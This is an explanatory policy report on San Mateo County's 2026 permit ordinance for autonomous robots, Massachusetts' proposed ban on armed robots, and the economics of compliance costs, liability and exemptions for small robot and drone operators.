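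By 15 September, when the board voted 4-0 to advance the ordinance, the draft no longer singled out humanoids. The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) described permits for certain robots that run on lithium-ion batteries and work partly without human control. The draft covered robots with cameras or sensors in spaces open to workers or the public, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026). The ordinance was to take effect 30 days after final adoption, which presumably came on 29 September, seven weeks after the resolution.

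*The Future Is Here!* (2026), a summary by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis that National Law Review also published, gives the definition now in force. A "covered robot" is any untethered physical machine with full or partial autonomy that "mimics, replaces, or supplements human movement or activity". The summary does not mention battery type. If the county has dropped the battery test, a maker cannot avoid needing a permit by switching to a different battery chemistry.

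| | August proposal | Ordinance in force |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Humanoids in commercial use | Most untethered robots with some autonomy, at businesses that serve the public |
| Supervision | A trained person on site at all times | A trained person on the premises while the robot is in a customer-facing area |
| Safety record | No active recalls and no pattern of catastrophic failure | The applicant submits recall notices, incident logs and malfunction logs |
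| Jobs | The county finds out whether robots cause layoffs | The business commits itself to a plan for displaced workers |

The largest change concerns jobs. In August Mueller said the legislation was not meant to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it, and stressed the value of the data permits would produce. The ordinance, however, requires a business to help the workers its robot displaces.

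### Which robots need a permit

A business needs a permit only if it sells goods or services and serves the public. The ordinance excludes stationary kiosks, automation that follows a fixed path, personal toys under 30 pounds and robots used only in private homes.

The ordinance covers a restaurant robot that finds its own way around chairs, but not one that runs along a track. A robot arm that makes coffee in a booth would probably count as a stationary kiosk. A warehouse that never admits customers falls outside the ordinance, even if its robots are heavier and faster than those in shops. A robot that a worker steers entirely by remote control would also fall outside it, because the robot has no autonomy.

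The definition also covers some simple machines, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in a café, which is untethered, chooses its own route and supplements human activity. It weighs less than 30 pounds, but it isn't a toy. Read literally, the ordinance requires the café owner to get a permit for it, with the same kinds of documents a hotel needs for a walking humanoid. County officials may decide not to enforce the ordinance against vacuum cleaners, but an owner would have to ask them to be sure.

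Each permit covers one robot and the locations where it may work. A business must get a new or updated permit before it adds a robot or moves one to a location the permit does not list. For example, a bakery with two branches can't lend a robot from one branch to the other unless the robot's permit lists both addresses.

The county thus builds a register of individual robots, the businesses responsible for them and approved places, but it does not receive the robots' positions. An inspector can look up where a robot is allowed to be, but must visit to check whether it is there. For a robot that stays in one restaurant, this is nearly as useful as live tracking and reveals much less about the business.

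Applicants give the robot's manufacturer and model. The county will presumably also need a serial number or similar identifier to tell identical robots apart, and an imported humanoid might already have one in China's 29-character format. After an accident, an investigator could use the Chinese code to identify the manufacturer and the county permit to identify the operator, the two parties most likely to matter.

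### What an application contains

The business must submit plans and certifications for manual emergency shutdown, battery safety, insurance, privacy and human supervision. It must also show that the robot leaves accessible paths clear and, where relevant, that it meets food safety rules. A local permit is well suited to checking the paths, because a robot that passes every factory test can still block a wheelchair user in a narrow aisle, and only someone who knows the shop can judge whether it will.

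A balancing humanoid may fall when it loses power, so a careful shutdown plan would specify when staff should cut the power at once and when they should let the robot sit or kneel first. It would also specify whether customers may use the shutdown control.

A small business cannot produce some of the other documents by itself, such as the third-party safety audits the ordinance requires. A café owner has neither the technical files nor the software access that an auditor needs, so in practice the manufacturer or dealer will have to supply the audit. A manufacturer with few customers in San Mateo may choose not to. This could effectively ban some models, including older ones that a business might have bought cheaply second-hand.

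The logs of incidents and malfunctions raise a similar difficulty. A new robot has no history at the customer's premises, so in a first application the business can at best describe what happened to the same model elsewhere. The county should learn more from a renewal a year later, because the business will by then have its own log. But the business keeps that log itself, and a business that records every minor incident will look worse than one that records almost nothing.

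The applicant must certify and document that it will protect consumers' privacy, following the county's guidelines. Jackson Lewis notes that the California Consumer Privacy Act may also apply. That act mostly covers larger companies and those that trade in personal data, so the county's certification requirement matters most for a business with one shop. The shop's owner may not know what the robot's cameras send to its manufacturer, and would need a written answer from the manufacturer before signing.

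### The plan for displaced workers

For each robot and location, the business must assess the economic impact and choose at least one of these commitments to the workers it displaces:

- move them to equivalent jobs at the same pay or better, and keep them for at least six months
- give them at least 60 days' written notice and severance of at least four weeks' standard pay
- pay the county an "automation impact fee", which supports services for people changing jobs

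The plan's effect will depend largely on the size of the fee, which the county sets. If the fee is lower than four weeks' pay, a business that wants to spend as little as possible will choose to pay it, and the displaced worker will get no money directly. A high fee would push businesses towards severance or redeployment.

The fee may also be open to legal challenge. California's constitution treats most local charges as taxes, which need voter approval. The exceptions include charges for the reasonable cost of issuing permits and carrying out inspections, but retraining a waiter is neither of these. The county could reply that the fee is optional because a business may choose another commitment instead.

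The plan also covers fewer jobs than it might appear to. A restaurant that buys a serving robot and then doesn't replace a waiter who leaves has arguably displaced nobody, and a new restaurant that opens with robots has no existing staff to protect. The county's figures will therefore miss jobs that businesses never create, which could be a large part of the effect Mueller wants to measure.

### Supervision and stopping after harm

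The San Mateo rule requires at least one trained supervisor on the premises whenever a robot operates in an area that faces customers or the public. This is looser than San Francisco's 2017 rule for delivery robots, which required an attendant within 30 feet of the robot. A supervisor in the back office would seem to satisfy the San Mateo rule, but might take half a minute to reach the shop floor.

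The rule requires at least one supervisor per premises, regardless of how many robots work there. A hotel can have one trained employee supervise ten robots, but a café with a single robot also needs a trained employee. If the café has two members of staff, both will probably need training, or the robot cannot be used whenever the trained one is off duty.

Requiring on-site supervision also rules out relying on remote staff alone. KQED reported that Tau Robotics, which hires out humanoids to clean homes and offices in San Francisco for $30 an hour, has people supervise them remotely. A San Mateo shop using the same arrangement would also need someone in the building. A remote worker may understand the machine better, but cannot lift it off a customer or lead people away from a burning battery.

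A business must immediately stop using a robot that it knows, or has reason to believe, has harmed a person or animal or been involved in an incident that threatens public safety. The business must report such an incident to the county's Code Compliance office within five business days. It must also report any incident that a safety professional responded to, even if nobody was hurt.

The duty to stop takes effect without a county order. This avoids one weakness of the Cruise case, in which the fleet kept driving for 22 days until the California DMV had learned enough to suspend it. But it depends on staff telling the owner about the harm and on the business accepting that its robot caused it. The wording sets no minimum injury, so a bruised shin or a stepped-on paw could be enough to trigger the duty.

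Jackson Lewis mentions no inspection or clearance required before the robot returns to work. An owner could presumably stop the robot, decide that the customer had tripped, and restart it the same afternoon, several days before the county heard about the incident. The duty concerns the robot that did the harm, so if the cause is a software fault, identical robots in the same restaurant may keep working with that fault unless the owner has reason to connect them to the incident.

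Five business days is slow compared with the 24 hours that operators would have to report injuries and damage under a proposed permit scheme for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County, Florida, according to Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026). County commissioners were due to vote on the proposal in November. A short deadline matters because video and sensor data may be lost within a week.

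A San Mateo business must also tell the county within five business days of finding a significant change in what its robot does, how it runs or where it works. Since a planned move needs approval beforehand, this duty seems most useful for changes the owner did not plan, such as a software update that lets a robot carry hot food for the first time.

To help inspectors reconstruct events, a business must also log complaints from the public, keep its permit records for at least three years after the permit expires, and allow inspections on reasonable notice. A business that operates without a permit or breaks its conditions can be fined, have its permit suspended or revoked, and face other civil or criminal consequences. The county does not appear to have published any count of permits in the ordinance's first five weeks, so the only evidence so far is the text of the rules.

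### Fires, evacuations and jobs

Mueller's main safety argument was about fires in lithium-ion batteries. These can start through thermal runaway, in which a damaged or faulty cell heats itself faster than it can cool, and the heat sets off the cells beside it. Richard Seguine, a spokesman for the firefighters' union, told the board that battery fires burn hotter than ordinary fires, release more toxins and need specialised equipment. Mueller wanted permit fees to pay for that equipment so that local taxpayers would not have to.

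The fire danger is real, but other battery-powered products share it. The fires Mueller described to ABC7 involved e-bikes, laptops and cars. A humanoid's battery typically stores from 0.5 to just over 2 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 0.5 for an e-bike and 60 or more for an electric car. A shop that charges a row of e-bikes needs no robot permit, though it may have more battery capacity on the premises than a restaurant with one humanoid.

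Mueller also warned that humanoids could get in the way of an evacuation, the Palo Alto Daily Post reported. A robot that stops in a doorway when the alarm sounds, or catches fire there, endangers people in a way that a parked e-bike does not. This risk is a better reason to check routes and exits than to charge for firefighting equipment.

Permit fees may not raise much. Miami-Dade officials estimated that enforcing their proposed scheme would require two inspectors and a clerk, costing $251,773 a year, and warned that permit income might be limited unless the industry grew substantially. A county with 100 robots would have to charge about $2,500 a year for each to cover that cost, and more to buy firefighting equipment. San Mateo could spend less by giving the work to existing inspectors.

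Julie Lind of the San Mateo County Central Labor Council, which represents unions, supported the resolution because of what robots might do to jobs and because it was unclear who would be accountable when something went wrong. She said she was already seeing trials of humanoids in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses. Most of those trials would need no permit, because the ordinance doesn't cover robots used only in private homes, or factories and warehouses that don't serve the public.

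Mueller added that if robots replace service workers, the county may have to provide more social services while collecting less tax. Nobody yet knows how large that effect would be in the county's unincorporated areas, but yearly permits would at least show how quickly businesses there are adopting robots.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it reasonable to start considering legislation, but told KQED that engineers were at least ten years from a humanoid that could do practical tasks. He said humanoids walk and do backflips well but have poor motor skills, partly because there is too little training data. He has estimated that large language models learned from the equivalent of 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoids holds about one year.

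Goldberg's forecast weakens the case for a humanoid permit more than the case for the ordinance the county adopted, which also covers the wheeled robots that already carry dishes and clean floors. Manufacturers have also shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, although that does not prove the machines are useful. If he is right about their motor skills, mass layoffs are less likely, but the county has more reason to want a trained person nearby.

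Holly Elmore, executive director of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, welcomed the resolution but said it was hard to anticipate enough of what could go wrong. One resident told ABC7 that humanoids would probably become part of everyday life, and another was uneasy about losing a job to a robot.

Neither ABC7 nor KQED quoted a shop owner or a robot maker, so the businesses that will have to comply are largely missing from the public argument. They would have grounds to object. The resolution the board voted on in August was about humanoids, so owners of wheeled serving robots had no reason to attend, but the draft five weeks later included their machines.

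### A ban on armed robots in Massachusetts

A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would let people use ordinary robots without permission but ban making, modifying, selling, owning or operating a robot fitted with a weapon. It would also ban using a robot to threaten a crime, or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's statement *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026).

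Offenders would face a mandatory prison sentence of 18 months to five years, and longer for repeat offences, as Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reported. Victims could sue for damages or ask a court to stop the conduct. The bill exempts the US military, the state's National Guard and some defence contractors.

The state's attorney general could grant waivers from the ban. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes them as covering research and education. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* is narrower. It limits one waiver to developing or testing technology meant to detect, prevent or reduce the unauthorised arming of robots, and another to educational or entertainment purposes.

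A film crew with a robot that carries a flamethrower could therefore apply. A laboratory studying how accurately an armed robot aims would struggle to qualify unless it could present the work as prevention or teaching. Few people have a good reason to arm a robot, so the attorney general could examine each request closely, which a county could not do for every restaurant's serving robots.

Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives and in some emergencies. They would need a warrant where constitutional protections apply, and their agencies would have to report regularly on how they use robots. Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he thought it would restrict police use of robots too much.

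Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs and humanoids, and two industry groups testified in July 2025 for the Senate's version of the Massachusetts proposal. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other companies had promised in 2022 not to arm their robots, so they would lose little business from the ban. It would also cover people who made no such promise, such as a customer who bolts a gun to a robot dog.

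On 16 July the bill was still with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*. Formal sessions were due to end on 31 July. After that date the legislature can still pass bills in informal sessions, but a single member's objection can stop one. Mintz had also suggested that legislators might add the ban to an economic development bill. It is unclear whether either chamber took the ban any further.

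### Shape, place or capability

San Mateo's August proposal would have required permits based on a robot's shape, while its ordinance requires them mainly based on where the robot works. The Massachusetts ban depends on what a robot can do or how someone uses it. Each of these criteria covers some harmless machines and misses some dangerous ones.

Shape is the easiest basis for a permit to recognise, but the least closely related to harm. Ameca, a talking humanoid that appeared at the San Mateo County Fair, cannot walk, so it cannot move into a fire exit. Pepper, a humanoid that greets customers, rolls on a wheeled base. The danger of falling over comes from the need to balance, which applies to some wheeled robots and not to all humanoids. A permit based on shape would also encourage makers to change a robot's appearance instead of its behaviour.

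Where a robot works determines who is exposed to it. Factory staff have usually agreed to work beside robots and been trained for it, but shop customers have done neither. A local inspector can also check where a robot works without technical knowledge. But a humanoid that needs a permit and a supervisor in a café needs neither to clean the home of a frail person who lives alone and may be unable to switch it off.

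Capability is the criterion most closely related to harm, and regulators already use it for drones, through weight limits and the EU's 80-joule threshold. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 4-kilogram vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 30 joules. A delivery robot at Pennsylvania's limits for pedestrian areas, 550 pounds and 12 miles per hour, has about 3,600 joules.

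On that measure alone, the humanoid would stay below the drone threshold, but it releases about 530 joules if it falls over. A capability test must therefore consider how a robot can fail as well as how it normally moves. It would also have to cover grip strength, heat and anything the robot carries. Some abilities matter mainly in combination. For example, a strong arm could endanger customers if it is on a mobile base in a crowded shop, but not if it is behind a fence.

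| Machine | Humanoid shape alone | San Mateo's ordinance | An 80-joule test that includes falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking humanoid serving in a café | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Robot vacuum cleaner in the same café | No permit | Permit, on a literal reading | No permit |
| Walking humanoid cleaning a private home | Permit | No permit | Permit |
| Walking humanoid in a closed warehouse | Permit | No permit | Permit |
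| Wheeled delivery robot at Pennsylvania's limits | No permit | Depends on whether it works at the business | Permit |

Capability is the hardest of these tests to keep up to date, because a software update can make a robot faster or enable it to use a knife without changing its shape or address. A regulator that relied on capability would need to hear about such updates. San Mateo's requirement to report material changes is a start, but a shop owner may not notice a new ability until the robot uses it.

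Another possible trigger is a robot's country of origin, as in the US restrictions of July 2026 on foreign robots. Nearly all humanoids come from Chinese companies, so such a restriction can affect most of the market. It may address worries about espionage or supply, but it does not distinguish safe robots from ones that might fall on customers.

Moe and Andrews argue against a single rule for all robots, and the café's vacuum cleaner supports their argument. A county could exempt machines below a set weight and speed and keep its permit for the rest. It would still have to decide whether to approve a robot once or at every site.

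San Mateo County assesses the robot and the location under a single permit. A company that rotates four identical robots among five restaurants must provide the required information for all 20 combinations of robot and restaurant, although it can do so in one application. Most of that information would be the same each time. The county could instead accept one safety audit for the model and check each restaurant's aisles, exits and staff training separately, which would take six assessments and a list of serial numbers. A business with one robot in one restaurant would benefit only if the manufacturer or another business had already paid for the audit.

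## What the duties cost small operators

A café with one robot cannot spread the cost of an audit or a permit application over several machines. Whether a regulator should still require them depends partly on what else would make the owner careful, which is mainly the threat of a lawsuit.

### Regulation or liability

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out a standard economic comparison of the two approaches. Steven Shavell is an economist at Harvard Law School, and the *Journal of Legal Studies* published the paper in 1984. He argued that the choice depends on four things:

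- whether the regulator or the business knows more about the risk
- whether the business could pay for the harm it might cause
- how likely a victim is to sue
- how much each approach costs to run

A business that understands its own risks, has plenty of money and expects victims to sue has good reason to take care without a regulator's instructions. Rules made in advance work better than the threat of a lawsuit when businesses can't pay damages, are seldom sued, or understand the danger less well than the regulator does.

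No one party knows all the risks of a shop robot. The café owner knows where children run, the manufacturer knows what the software does, and the county may eventually learn from incident reports which models fail. The chance of a lawsuit depends more on the type of machine. A customer hurt in a café knows whom to sue, but someone hit by a drone may never find its owner.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into a formula. An operator spends *x* on care and has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The accident does harm *h*, the victim sues with probability *q*, and the operator has assets *y*. The operator then chooses *x* to minimise

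*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the operator's assets, because a court can't collect more than the operator has. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is larger than the operator's own cost whenever victims don't always sue or the operator can't pay in full.

Suppose a serious robot accident causes $500,000 of harm and the victim sues 80% of the time. A café with $50,000 and no insurance would expect to pay $40,000 per accident. A precaution that costs $500 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 0.4% to 0.2% would prevent $1,000 of harm a year on average, but save the café only $80. An owner who thought only about money wouldn't buy it. A hotel chain that could pay the full damages would buy it, because it would save $800 a year.

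This makes the case for regulating small operators stronger than the case for regulating large ones. But a regulator that can't judge each operator's risk has to set one standard for everyone. In Shavell's model, the best single standard suits an operator of average risk, so safer operators spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

Shavell therefore recommended using regulation and liability together in most cases. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous operators above it. But if operators have so little to lose that a lawsuit hardly affects them, the standard should be as high as it would be without liability. This complicates the case for exempting small operators, since the ones least able to afford a permit are often the ones a lawsuit would influence least.

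Regulation is also more expensive to enforce in one respect, because a regulator checks conduct whether or not it causes harm, while a court examines it only after harm has occurred (Shavell 2012). If each of 1,000 robots had a 0.2% yearly risk of a serious accident, there would be about two such accidents a year but 1,000 permit renewals. Lawsuits are expensive too, and Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

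In theory, courts could make up for operators who escape liability by charging the others more. If victims can trace only 38% of offenders, as in the earlier drone example, damages would have to be about 2.6 times the harm (1/0.38) to restore the right incentive. For a $500,000 injury that is $1.3 million, which a one-drone business is unlikely to have. Registration helps victims trace a larger share of offenders, but insurance is needed to ensure that those offenders can pay.

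### Cost per machine

An operator's compliance cost per machine is *F*/*n* + *v*, where *F* is the fixed cost of compliance regardless of fleet size, *n* is the number of machines, and *v* is the extra cost of each one. Writing an emergency plan is mostly a fixed cost, while a registration fee for each drone is part of *v*. The figures below assume that *F* is $10,000 a year and *v* is $500.

| Machines | Fixed cost per machine | Extra cost of each | Total per machine |
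|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $500 | $10,500 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| 100 | $100 | $500 | $600 |

The operator with one machine pays 17.5 times as much per machine as the operator with 100. If a duty prevents harm worth *b* per machine each year, its benefit exceeds its cost only for operators with more than *F*/(*b* − *v*) machines. With *b* at $1,500, the break-even point is ten machines. If the regulator could simplify the paperwork enough to cut *F* to $1,000, the duty would break even for an operator with one machine, with no change to the requirements for the machine itself.

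Fee scales vary in how much of the charge is fixed. California's $3,600 permit for testing driverless cars covers up to ten cars, so a company with one pays $3,600 per car and a company with ten pays $360. San Francisco's charges for testing delivery robots depend much more on the number of robots. According to SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing*, the city approved extension fees of $555 for one robot, $1,010 for two and $1,465 for three. Each fee is $100 plus $455 per robot, so a company with three pays $488 per robot, only 12% less than a company with one.

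San Francisco gives a larger discount for additional robots, with an application fee of $860 for one robot and $1,995 for three, or $665 each. The permit lasts 180 days, and the city can extend it twice, by 90 days each time. If the city charges for each extension, testing one robot for almost a year costs $1,970 in fees, not including the attendant's pay.

### A café with one robot

The cost of San Mateo County's robot permit is harder to estimate because the county still has to set the fees, including one related to fire safety, according to National Law Review. As a rough guide, San Mateo County (2024) lists flat fees of $187 to $280 for many small plan reviews and inspections for buildings. One review at the lower rate and one inspection at the higher rate would cost $467.

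The table uses that sum for the permit. The other figures are all assumptions, and so is the premise that the robot replaced none of the café's staff.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permit fee | County building fees as a stand-in | $467 |
| Application | 30 hours of the owner's time at $50 | $1,500 |
| Safety audit | The café's share of an audit the manufacturer arranges | $2,000 |
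| Insurance | Additional premium | $1,000 |
| Training | Two workers for eight hours each at $25 | $400 |
| Logs and reports | One hour of the owner's time a month | $600 |
| Total before supervision | | $5,967 |

The largest possible cost is having a trained supervisor on the premises. If the robot works eight hours a day for 300 days a year, it needs 2,400 hours of supervision. The cost depends almost entirely on whether someone already there can supervise the robot.

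Suppose the robot saves three hours of staff time a day, worth $22,500 a year at $25 an hour, and costs $9,000 a year to lease. The café would gain $13,500 a year before the cost of complying with the rules.

| Who supervises | Extra wages | Total cost of the rules | Café's yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff already on shift | $0 | $5,967 | Gains $7,533 |
| Existing staff, with paid cover for 10% of the hours | $6,000 | $11,967 | Gains $1,533 |
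| Someone who does nothing else | $60,000 | $65,967 | Loses $52,467 |

Since the supervisor only has to be present, a barista can apparently supervise while making coffee. The café would do best to train all six workers, which costs $800 more than training two but far less than paying for cover when the trained ones are away. But if the county interpreted "training" as a 40-hour course, training all six would cost $6,000 and most of the savings would disappear.

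A layoff would change the result too. Four weeks' severance for a full-time worker on $25 an hour costs $4,000, enough to turn the middle case into a loss for that year.

Even in the cheapest case, at $5,967 per robot, the rules would have to prevent one $500,000 accident a year for about every 84 robots in use to be worth their cost. That is about 1.2% per robot a year, six times the 0.2% risk assumed earlier. Nobody has reliable accident rates for shop robots yet, and this calculation leaves out the rules' other aims, such as protecting privacy and keeping aisles clear.

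A large business would save less here than the general formula implies. A chain of 100 cafés with one robot each could share the audit and application work, but it would still have to train staff and keep logs in every café. On the same assumptions, it would pay at least $2,502 per robot. The single café pays about 2.4 times that, not 17.5 times, because much of the cost of supervision and record-keeping is incurred separately at each café.

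### Official estimates for drones

The FAA estimated the cost of Remote ID by forecasting the number of drones over ten years and adding up what manufacturers, owners, flying clubs and the agency would spend. It then subtracted the value of the time that it and the police would save on investigations. The estimated net cost of the final 2021 rule was about $227 million at a 3% discount rate, or $26.6 million a year. The corresponding total for the 2019 proposal was $582 million.

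The FAA put a money value mainly on the investigation time the rule would save. It also described improvements in safety and security and the possibility of more advanced drone flights, but didn't price them. The rule could therefore do more good than harm despite its net cost. US transport officials value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so preventing two or three deaths a year would cover that cost.

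Cost forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. DJI commissioned a study by the economist Christian Catalini, who put the cost of the FAA's 2019 proposal at $5.6 billion, almost ten times the agency's own figure. He expected drone owners to pay much more for internet subscriptions than the FAA had assumed. DJI had an interest in a high estimate, but the FAA later dropped the internet requirement.

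The final rule costs someone with one drone fairly little because most of its cost depends on the number of drones. The FAA's yearly cost figure is about $32 for each of the roughly 825,000 individual commercial and hobby registrations current in late 2025, although manufacturers and the FAA bear some of that. Manufacturers pay the large fixed cost of designing the equipment and spread it over thousands of sales, while an owner with an old drone only has to buy a module.

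US agencies must study how their rules affect small businesses, unless they certify that the rules will not significantly affect many of those businesses. The FAA published such a study for Remote ID. But the government's definition of "small" depends on the industry, and an aircraft manufacturer with 1,500 employees can qualify. A rule that looks affordable for small businesses on average can therefore still be too expensive for a photographer who owns one drone.

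Part 108, the unfinished rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight, would have larger fixed costs. It would cover uses from package delivery to flight testing (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*). The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still going on when Ryan wrote, four days before the legal deadline, so the final rule's cost and small-business estimates were not public either.

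The FAA's proposal ran to more than 700 pages and drew over 3,000 comments, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). At two minutes a page, it takes about 23 hours to read, and an operator with one drone has as much to read as an operator with 100. The comments show what worried the industry, but they can't replace a survey of costs because people with strong views or paid lawyers are more likely to comment.

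A fair estimate would also count the costs of the present system, including observers' pay. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that operators without a waiver may need observers along the route. For example, a company that placed an observer every two miles along a 30-mile pipeline would need 15 of them. At $30 an hour for two hours, they would cost $900 per flight. If complying with Part 108 cost $15,000 a year and removed the need for observers, the company would break even at about 17 flights a year. A company that inspects weekly would save money, but one that inspects monthly would spend less by keeping its observers.

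### Compliance costs by size of firm

The formula suggests that the smallest firms always bear the heaviest burden. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tested this across the American economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They combined records of each workplace's jobs with descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate the share of a firm's wage bill spent on complying with government rules. That share averaged between 1.34% and 3.33% from 2002 to 2014. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* separately estimated that federal paperwork alone took up 3.2% of working hours.

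In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang compare firms of different sizes. At firms with around 500 employees, compliance took up roughly 1.47 times as large a share of wages as at the smallest firms, and 1.18 times as large a share as at the biggest ones.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* gives three possible reasons. Fixed costs matter less as a firm grows, which would explain the fall from medium to large firms. Many rules have tiers that spare small firms, and regulators enforce rules unevenly across firms of different sizes. These last two reasons would help explain why the smallest firms spend less than medium ones.

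The result is weak evidence against exemptions, because existing exemptions may be keeping the smallest firms' costs down. San Mateo's ordinance has no tier for small businesses, so a café there faces the fixed costs without the relief that many other rules give small firms.

The measure also excludes spending on outside lawyers, accountants and compliance advisers, as Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge. They cite industry surveys in which such advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a café without compliance staff may depend on them much more. A wage-based measure may also miss the unpaid evenings an owner spends on forms, and it can't count businesses that the rules deterred from buying a robot.

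### Ways to lighten the load

Regulators have several ways to reduce these costs, and each gives up some oversight.

| Measure | Main saving for a small operator | Oversight lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight threshold | All costs for light machines | Who owns light machines that film people or get in the way of aircraft |
| Fleet-size tier | Fixed costs of a full licence | Formal safety management in small companies |
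| Duty on the manufacturer | Technical tests and documents | How the machine fits a particular site |
| Shared insurance | A cheaper, simpler policy | The link between an operator's care and its premium |
| Lower fees | Part of the permit charge | Money for inspections |
| Research waiver | Requirements unsuited to a trial | A common standard and comparable results |

A weight threshold is the easiest to administer, since an owner only has to weigh the machine. It also encourages manufacturers to build machines just below the limit, as DJI has done with 249-gram drones. Britain regains some of the lost oversight by setting a lower limit for drones with cameras. Weight thresholds help few small businesses with ground robots, because a robot strong enough to be useful is usually too heavy to be exempt.

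Part 108, as proposed in 2025, would base a drone operator's duties on fleet size. A company could run up to 100 active delivery drones, or 25 for surveying or farm work, with a permit, which is simpler to get than a certificate. A larger fleet would need a certificate and a formal system for managing safety. A company with 25 survey drones would therefore face the whole extra cost when it bought its 26th. If that cost were $100,000 a year, the operator might stop growing or set up a second company.

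The number of drones is also a poor measure of how badly one of them could hurt somebody. A single drone over a crowded street can do more damage than 20 over empty fields. Part 108 would partly account for this because its certificates also depend on population density, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*.

Putting duties on the manufacturer saves the most money where every operator would otherwise repeat the same test. A $50,000 audit adds $50 to the price of each robot if the manufacturer sells 1,000, but few cafés could afford to commission their own. China's draft code rules would require manufacturers to file the records. But a manufacturer can't check whether a café has blocked its fire exit with a charging dock, so somebody still has to inspect the site. Small manufacturers, like small operators, have few machines over which to spread a fixed cost.

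Compulsory insurance deals directly with operators who can't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005) explains that someone with enough assets to cover that harm has the right incentives, both to take care and to decide whether the activity is worthwhile. Insurance can stand in for those assets, but only if the insurer charges careless operators more. At the 0.2% risk used earlier, a pool of 1,000 cafés would expect two $500,000 claims a year, or $1,000 per café before the insurer's running costs. A careless café with a 1% risk ought to pay $5,000. If every café pays $1,000, the careless one has little reason to improve.

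Insurers can reduce this problem by inspecting premises or making operators pay part of each claim, but both add costs that the pool was meant to avoid. Insurers might also keep their accident records private, so a regulator that relied on the pool should require insurers to report those records.

The permit fee is 8% of the café's cost before supervision, so halving it would save only about 4%, and the owner would still have to fill in the same forms. Lower fees also leave less money for inspections unless taxpayers make up the difference. San Mateo County already charges shops a yearly fee for each commercial scale, which state law caps at the county's cost of inspecting or testing the device (Widdel, *Introduction of Ordinance Increasing Annual Device Registration Fees*). A similar cap on robot fees would at least stop small operators from paying for unrelated services.

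Waivers suit unusual projects for which a general rule makes no sense. In November 2026 the FAA gave Skyways a waiver to fly a drone from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). The flight was to inspect a pipeline route and simulate a delivery. But preparing a waiver application is itself a fixed cost, which a company working with Shell can probably bear more easily than a farmer can. Results from separate waivers are also hard to compare unless the FAA asks every holder for the same data.

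### How much coverage an exemption gives up

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument against leaving machines out of a register. It proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would give each AI agent a registered record that names a legally responsible person and limits what the agent may do. Software would check those limits before the agent acts. The paper's definition of an agent includes drones, driverless vehicles and robots.

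Some argue that a register can prevent less harm the longer a government waits to require it. An agent created before registration has no record of who made or authorised it, and any copies it makes may be untraceable too. The share of agents the government can control therefore shrinks as the delay grows. An exemption has a similar effect because it also leaves machines outside the register.

The argument about delay is weaker for robots than for software. A robot can't copy its own body, and a government can apply the rules to older machines later, as China's draft would do with old serial numbers.

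Exemptions weaken a shared traffic system more than they weaken a register used to trace owners. To trace the owner of a robot that hits a pedestrian, only that robot needs to be registered, so a register that covers 70% of robots can help in about 70% of such accidents, if exempt robots are just as dangerous as registered ones. When two drones need to identify each other to avoid a collision, both must take part in the system. At 70% coverage, both do so in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of random encounters.

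An exemption can also cover a larger share of machines than of harm. FAA estimates imply that 30% to 40% of American small drones are too light to need registration when people fly them for fun. Because they are so light, these drones probably cause a much smaller share of serious injuries to people on the ground.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robots. Three hundred people own one each, and 20 companies run the other 700. At the earlier rates of $10,000 per operator and $500 per robot, licensing them all costs $3.7 million a year. Exempting the 300 people with one robot cuts the cost by 85%, to $550,000, but leaves 30% of the robots unrecorded.

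If the city instead asked those 300 owners only to register, at $20 each, the total would be $556,000 and every robot would have a responsible person on record. The city would know less about how the small operators run their robots, but it could trace all the operators that complied. Blycha and colleagues' case for wide coverage therefore supports a cheap register for everyone much better than a full licence. They warn that prescriptive licensing could drive developers elsewhere, and they would limit the government's role to running or accrediting the register and requiring agents to be on it.

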